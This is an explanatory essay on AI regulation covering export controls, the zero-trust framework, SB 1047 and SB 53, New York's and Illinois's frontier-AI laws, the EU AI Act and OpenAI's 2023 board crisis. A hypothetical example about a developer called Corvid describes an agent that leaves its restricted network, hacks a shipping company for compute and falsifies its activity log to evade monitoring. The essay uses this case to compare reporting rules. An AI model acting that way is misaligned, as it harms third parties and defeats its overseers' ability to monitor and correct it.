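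This evidence gives people who believe in regulatory capture a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove them right. The same department refused about three-quarters of the chips that companies wanted to send to China, including most of Alibaba's request, and a fully captured regulator would have approved more.

Huang testified that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. But senators pressed him on his November 2025 claim that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* notes that Nvidia's chief lawyer had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list by then. Huang said he learned of this only later. After hearing both men in private, Mast told reporters that Nvidia had controls suited to a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia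 CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer, created a board committee on export controls and introduced software to help detect smuggling. Huang conceded in his testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia had little commercial reason to do any of this sooner, because selling to a smuggler who pays in full and buys again is profitable, and any harm falls on people outside the sale.

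## The "zero trust" proposal and the campaign against corporate power

Some advocates of regulation are more concerned about corporate power than extinction. Accelerationists expect competition to discipline AI companies, but these advocates think a handful of companies already control too much for that to work. They worry most about discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and monopoly, which could all get worse even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

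Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) is the clearest statement of this view. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, wrote it with the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The name comes from computer security, where administrators of a "zero trust" network check every user and device, including those already inside. The three groups released the framework in August 2023, when big technology companies were, in Accountable Tech's words, "jockeying to secure a new era of self-regulation". EPIC (2023) reported that Barack Obama put the framework on a public reading list that November.

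### Old laws, flat bans and proof before release

The groups want officials to start by enforcing existing laws. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. Accountable Tech suspects that executives praise slower plans, such as a new federal agency for AI, because those plans postpone any penalty. But existing laws protect people only while the government wants to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages a group although nobody intended it. Software that learns from past hiring decisions tends to discriminate in this way.

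The groups want new rules to be bright lines, meaning flat bans that an official can apply without weighing each case. They would ban predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, software that claims to read emotions, and fully automated hiring and firing. A company with many lawyers can argue for years about whether a risk is acceptable, but it has less to argue about if the practice itself is illegal. But a ban on reading emotions, without exceptions, would also stop an app that helps an autistic person interpret faces. Some bans are also less clear than they look. If a manager approves 500 automated rejections an hour, a human has technically made each decision, so a ban on fully automated hiring might not apply.

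The most far-reaching demand is that companies prove their systems are not harmful, both before and after release. The groups model this on drug approval. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, so a company begins trials knowing that its drug will probably fail. Accountable Tech does not ask for an equivalent agency for AI, and accepts that AI rules would have to change faster. The comparison suggests a milder standard than the groups' wording does, because drug regulators ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and hardly any useful drug is completely harmless.

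### How a hiring tool would reach the market

Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The table compares releasing the tool under a typical company policy, invented for this example, with releasing it under the framework. Laws against discrimination apply in both cases.

| Stage | The company's own policy | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company chooses the features | No fully automated decisions, no biometric data, no reading of emotions |
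| Testing | The company chooses the tests and the passing mark | The company documents foreseeable harms and shows that the tool works as advertised; regulators can demand more tests |
| Unclear results | The company may release the tool | The tool stays off the market until the company has better evidence |
| Publication | Optional | A public version of the documents goes into a federal database |
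| After release | The company handles complaints | Independent auditors with full access check civil rights and privacy every year |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the company tries the tool on 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and it recommends 30 from one group and 25 from the other. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 17 points against the second group to 7 points in its favour. A rejected applicant could not prove discrimination with this test, and the company could not prove there was none. The tool would therefore stay on the market if applicants bore the burden of proof, and come off it if the company did. Testing 10,000 applicants from each group would shrink the margin to about one point. The company can afford such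 a test far more easily than an applicant can, and zero trust would give it a reason to run one.

A company's own checks sometimes work. By 2015 Amazon had found that an experimental recruiting tool was marking down women for technical jobs, and it later abandoned the project. But the public learned of this only in 2018, from Reuters, and would probably not have known if Amazon had kept the tool. Lawsuits are a slow substitute for internal checks. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating. A judge did not let other older applicants join his age discrimination claim until May 2025.

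Requiring proof before release can also do harm. Human recruiters discriminate too, so if the hiring tool is fairer than they are, every month of testing leaves applicants with the worse alternative. A sensible standard would compare the tool with whatever it replaces. Expensive approval could also shut out smaller rivals, as accelerationists warn. A hiring tool is relatively easy to test because it has one purpose. A general-purpose language model can rank CVs, write a wedding speech or find a flaw in a bank's software, and nobody can test every use in advance. The groups would apply the same burden of proof to such models but use different tests, which they do not describe.

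### Control of the cloud, and antitrust as a remedy

Testing each product would leave the same few companies in charge of what gets built. In *Artificial Power*, a report for AI Now, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They trace this power to data and computing. Since about 2012, researchers have improved AI largely by using more of both, and the companies that had the most could steer the field. Newer companies depend on them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

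Concentration can make an ordinary flaw much worse. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, a good applicant to ten employers that use unrelated tools has about a one in ten million chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same tool and it judges the CV the same way each time, the chance is 20%. Brennan and colleagues similarly argue that a single outage could stop all the banks, hospitals and schools that share one cloud provider at once.

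In 2023, Accountable Tech and its partners proposed barring dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI systems or holding a stake in them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres. Under the proposal, Google would have to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, and Microsoft would have to give up its share of OpenAI. The groups note that American law has separated railways, banks and telephone companies from businesses that rely on their networks. The rule would not address Nvidia's position in the chip market, which may be as important.

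Brennan and colleagues also want governments to break up big companies. When they wrote, federal judges had found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology, and the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI offered to buy it, which Brennan and colleagues took as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach customers without Big Tech's infrastructure. But in September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to order the sale, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google. He made Google share some search data with rivals instead. Two months later another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta. Both rulings were setbacks for those who hoped to limit AI companies' power through the courts.

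In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues called the AI boom a bubble and wrote that no profit-making uses existed "or are even on the horizon". This part of the report has aged badly. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. High revenue doesn't prove that the company is profitable, and a crash is still possible. But their argument about corporate power doesn't depend on a bubble, and it gets stronger if the companies succeed.

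Antitrust also works against some of what doomers want. Breaking up large developers could increase the number of companies building AI, and with it the chance that one of them makes a fatal mistake. Competition law can also make it legally risky for rivals to agree to slow down, because courts may treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion.

### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

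In 2023 Accountable Tech and its partners accused AI executives of playing up the risk of extinction in public while lobbying in private against meaningful rules. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers make a similar charge against the doomers. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, she and her co-authors on that paper replied that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and companies do with it.

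*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the complaints on both sides. Ethicists complain that talk of extinction diverts money and regulators' time from people already being hurt by biased software. They say it also helps companies recruit staff and attract investors by implying that their products are enormously powerful. People worried about extinction complain that ethicists answer them with insults instead of arguments, and that working only on present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Much of the quarrel comes from a factual disagreement. Most ethicists think the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future is negligible, while the other side expects that somebody will eventually be able to build it.

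The charge of flattery fits executives better than campaigners. A chief executive who says his product might end the world is also advertising its power, whereas the treaty MIRI proposes would destroy the market for the next version. Campaigners can still help the companies unintentionally if investors take their warnings as evidence that the technology is powerful and ignore their calls to stop developing it.

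Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. Coefficient Giving's large grants for AI risk show that one side is well financed, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

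In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argue that the feud mainly helps industry lobbyists. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023. She and Arnold list policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, including more technical expertise in government, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure of companies' test results, and clear liability for harm. Both camps also need better measurement, since there are few reliable ways to compare AI systems for bias or dangerous abilities.

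Agreement is harder to reach on audits. Arnold and Toner want AI companies to hire outside auditors, as they do for their accounts, with a public board to oversee the auditors. Accountable Tech distrusts auditors paid by the company and thinks rules built mainly on auditing strengthen the industry's leaders. It accepts independent audits after release, but only in addition to proof beforehand. A public board might make paid auditors more honest, but it would not settle who bears the risk when an honest audit is inconclusive, as with the 200 job applicants.

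### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* also warns that conflicts get worse when people sort themselves into camps that agree on everything. They get milder when each camp has "surprising validators", people whose support nobody expected. The campaign to restrain AI companies had two of them at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, where Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, spoke one after the other. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Other speakers included senators from both parties, the head of a teachers' union and a Catholic archbishop.

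The institute built the event around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles cover both sides of the older quarrel. Signatories repeat the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They also oppose AI monopolies and want companies to test chatbots "like drugs" before release, with criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. An organisation best known for warning about superintelligence has adopted much of its critics' programme, which is some evidence that one concern need not displace the other. But signing requires little commitment. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, signed the declaration, although Microsoft is one of the three cloud companies that the zero-trust groups would bar from owning large AI systems.

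Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI is dangerous, that Congress is too slow, and that the people who run AI companies have too much power. In an earlier Senate speech, which Common Dreams' *Who Will Be in Charge?* reported, Sanders asked whether a few billionaires should shape humanity's future "without any democratic input or oversight". According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon told the assembly that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reported that he also said AI companies were using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". Andreessen makes almost the same accusation, but he opposes the government intervention that Bannon wants.

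Sanders and Bannon differed on nearly everything that would come next. Sanders wants a law that permanently bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development until safety rules exist. His office announced the bill on 23 September (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Press Releases*). *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping. Bannon wants Trump to act by executive order, cut China off from American chips and send home Chinese citizens who work in American AI laboratories. Sanders's treaty would need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which Bannon wants to isolate.

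Sanders's plans for the companies have also changed. In November 2025 he said companies such as OpenAI should be broken up, though Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) quotes him explaining that he meant technology "designed to benefit ordinary people". By June 2026 he was arguing in an op-ed that the public should own half of the big AI companies. Public ownership would spread the profits, but it would leave the companies intact and give the government a financial interest in the firms it is supposed to restrain.

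Distrust of the companies can unite critics as different as Sanders and Bannon because they need to agree only on who should not be in charge. Sanders fears what the companies will do to workers, while Bannon fears for national power. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative who has spent years fighting what he calls Big Tech censorship shares nearly all of Sanders's fears but is reluctant to ask for new regulation. These critics would find it harder to agree on a rule, because it would give power to somebody else and they would choose different people.

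For the moment, Sanders's treaty and Bannon's executive action both depended on Trump. The day before the assembly, he had called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

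## Laws that bind the largest developers: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Unlike Sanders and Bannon, state legislators could act without the president's help. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, and New York and Illinois then adopted laws with much of the same wording. The European Union's own rules carry far larger fines and let it take a model off the market.

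### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or help cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

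Much of the opposition concerned liability. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard that American courts already apply in negligence cases, so supporters argued that it mostly spelled out an existing duty. Opponents replied that nobody yet knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology. They also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for how others used them.

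The bill divided people who usually agreed. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while their fellow Turing Award winner LeCun opposed it. Musk supported it although he owned an AI company. OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, chiefly that the state not punish developers before any harm or imminent threat. Wiener accepted several of them, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

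In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. His point about size was fair, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than exempt the largest. His point about use suits a hiring tool better than a general model, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

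### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener built the new bill around the group's recommendations on transparency. The state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing, on 29 September 2025, as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta.

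The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had objected to judging models by size. He had much less reason to object this time, because the law uses size mainly to decide who must provide information, and a rough measure does less harm there than in deciding who may release a product.

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework describing how they identify dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased models and manage the dangers of using models inside the company. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The law defines a catastrophic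 risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Wiener dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and the yearly audit. The deadline for reporting an incident went from 72 hours to 15 days. The maximum fine became $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's cost.

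The most important remaining duty is for a large developer to comply with its own framework. Legislators noted in the preamble to SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law lets the attorney general fine a company that breaks the promises in its framework, but the company decides how much to promise. A company that commits to a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips that test, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

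An early dispute concerned such wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied violating the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

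### How the New York and Illinois laws differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. Its original text, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing one that did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

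The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. They removed the ban on risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

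Illinois's SB 315 makes it the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, a duty that California had dropped. The bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, and the governor signed it in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the house leaders of both parties among its sponsors.

The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

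| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, including later retraining | Same | Same |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes; describes how the company "approaches" each risk | Yes; describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk | Yes; wording close to California's |
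| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle these risks | None in the act | For employees who handle these risks |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
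| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The strictest version of each rule will often apply nationwide, because a company that offers its models across the country cannot easily avoid any of the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a de facto national standard. Federal attempts to override state laws threaten that standard, and the three legislatures planned for federal rules differently. California and New York can let developers meet incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, while Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires outside audits.

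An auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer has published the required documents, followed its framework and given senior staff enough authority to carry it out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. But a company with a weak framework could pass by following it, because the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe enough. The developer can redact the report to protect things such as trade secrets or security before giving the state a copy.

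### Who will check the auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about outside reviewers of AI, saying that the technology demanded "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models. A state agency will ensure that they have the necessary expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An April 2025 draft of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, also allowed members of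 the public to report misconduct by auditors on the registry.

California will therefore vet AI auditors, but it won't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, though they must find competent ones themselves. The two laws could work well together if developers covered by the Illinois law chose auditors from California's list. That list may be short, because few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier model. Virginia has also ordered a study of independent verification (DLA Piper, 2026).

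### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and the general-purpose models behind many of them. Since August 2025, companies that put such a model on the European market have had to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

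A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model around the time of release. Outside evaluators must usually also test the model.

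OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

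The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it. A company that refuses, or breaks the rules, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

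The Act is weaker in one respect, because it mostly applies only once a company puts a model on the European market. It would largely not apply to a model that an American developer kept for its own research. The three state laws require developers to report on the risks of internal use, a requirement that matters more as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

### One incident under each law

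Corvid is a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model in Europe and America and also uses it internally. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 6 March 2028, its engineers discover that an agent running on the model has left its restricted network and hacked into a shipping company to use its computers. The agent also falsified its activity log to evade Corvid's monitoring. The shipping company loses $40 million, but nobody is hurt.

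The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and most of it does not apply here. The damage is far below $1 billion, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Corvid has to report the break-in only if the agent's deception of its developer happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Corvid makes the first judgment about that. If the agent had broken in without hiding anything, Corvid would probably not have to tell any of the three states.

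If Corvid decides that the incident qualifies, it must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. In New York the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Corvid has until 21 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these laws lets officials force Corvid to switch the agent off. A state attorney general could sue for up to $1 million if Corvid reported late or had broken its own framework, and in Illinois the next auditor would check whether Corvid had followed the framework. If the agent had broken into a hospital and put patients in immediate danger, Corvid would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

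Under the European code of practice, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so Corvid would have until Saturday, 11 March. The Commission could then investigate and ask Corvid to restrict or withdraw the model. SB 1047 would also have covered more than the laws that replaced it. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm. Corvid might therefore have had to report by Thursday even without the falsified log.

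The narrow American definition also matters for the real break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Assuming the break-in injured no one and caused less than $1 billion in damage, California's deadline would have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way the evaluation was not designed to provoke.

### Disclosure, insiders and outside checks

Because a developer knows more about its models than any official does, these laws require it to write down what it knows, and they punish false statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still leave out bad news, so California and Illinois protect employees who report it. Illinois also requires an auditor, since employees can be wrong or too junior to know all the relevant facts. New York relies almost entirely on what companies disclose.

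SB 53's protection for employees is strong but narrow. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can sue, as Wilson Sonsini notes, whereas only the attorney general can sue for the law's other penalties. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee on the investigation every month. But these rules cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. That would probably include someone like David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, but not an engineer in another department who saw the falsified log. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections also apply only to reports made inside the company, to the attorney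 general or to federal authorities, so they do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper.

Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported plants over the legal limit as just within it. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The Illinois rules on financial ties and fees remove the crudest incentives for leniency, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Legislators could fix this by having the state assign auditors, for instance from California's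 registry.

### Disclosure without a power to stop a release

Critics object that a company can disclose a danger, comply with every American law and release the model anyway. The fines do little to prevent this. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in each state, about as much revenue as Anthropic was earning every eight minutes in July 2026. Suppose Corvid's framework requires another 30 days of testing, and the new model would bring in a fifth of its revenue. Waiting would cost about $33 million in sales, while ignoring the framework would cost at most $3 million in fines across all three states. A European fine could reach $60 million, so waiting would be cheaper if Corvid expected the Commission to impose a fine that large.

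Supporters can answer that other people act on what a company discloses. Business customers may avoid a model with poor test results, and insurers may charge more to cover it. If someone is harmed, their lawyer can compare the company's conduct with its published framework. This argument is fairly strong for frameworks and risk assessments, which are public, but weak for incidents, because the reports are confidential and the states will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But customers who could switch to a competitor may never hear of an incident, and the officials who learn most about it have no power to halt the system.

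The power to stop releases would not be enough by itself either. Officials in Brussels have this power, but they will often depend on the developer's own tests to decide when to use it. MIRI would add that a hostile system could pass those tests. Disclosure is more useful as preparation for stronger rules. If the reports reveal serious incidents every few months, legislators will have much better evidence for a licensing law than they had in 2024, but the reports will not help anyone prepare for a catastrophe that comes before any smaller incident.

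### Which companies backed the laws

The laws burden large developers more than small ones, which does not support accelerationists' suspicion that large companies want such laws to burden smaller rivals. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million need not publish a framework or hire an auditor. If they train a model using more than 10^26 operations, they must publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

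The companies' positions don't fit the theory well either. Most large developers opposed SB 1047. Of the leading ones, only Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta created a political fund to support California candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. In New York, even Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker version that Hochul signed. A16z opposed SB 53, and Leading the Future, a political group it helps to fund, campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

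The companies disagreed most sharply over a different bill, in Illinois, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. The bill would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A developer that met them could cause such harm through ordinary carelessness and owe its victims nothing. That would benefit a large developer much more than any barrier to start-ups in SB 53.

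The record contains stronger evidence that companies weakened rules than that they used rules against competitors. The final laws suit the leading developers somewhat, because they mostly require what those developers already did and cost them little. Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 out of sincere concern, because complying would cost it little, or for both reasons.

The exemption for small companies can apply to well-funded laboratories that have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. Such a laboratory could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without owing the states a safety framework or an audit. New York's original bill, which defined large developers by what they spent on computing, could have covered it.

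## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised, and what became of it

The American state laws mostly hold developers to promises they write themselves. Such promises are more useful if it is clear when they apply, if outsiders can check whether the company kept them, and if the company faces consequences for breaking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the industry's most ambitious promises. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business. Anthropic published rules about when it would stop and gave independent trustees a say over its board.

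### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, so nobody could own it or take its profits. Training bigger models soon cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investment. To limit the investors' influence, it promised that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary and owe its duty to humanity, and that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

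An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $5 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that hardly any company ever has. OpenAI planned for that case because a company whose machines did much of the world's work could collect a large share of its income.

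The cap, which came with a number, was a much clearer promise than the board's duty to humanity. In its 2018 charter OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day.

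The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to its models. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and those shares would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

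In 2024 Toner gave her side, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check them against Toner's account.

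OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for a successor. California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave at once, and Microsoft had the computers and the licence they needed to continue their research. According to the employees' letter, the board had said that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if the research stopped with the company, but the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, which no charity controlled.

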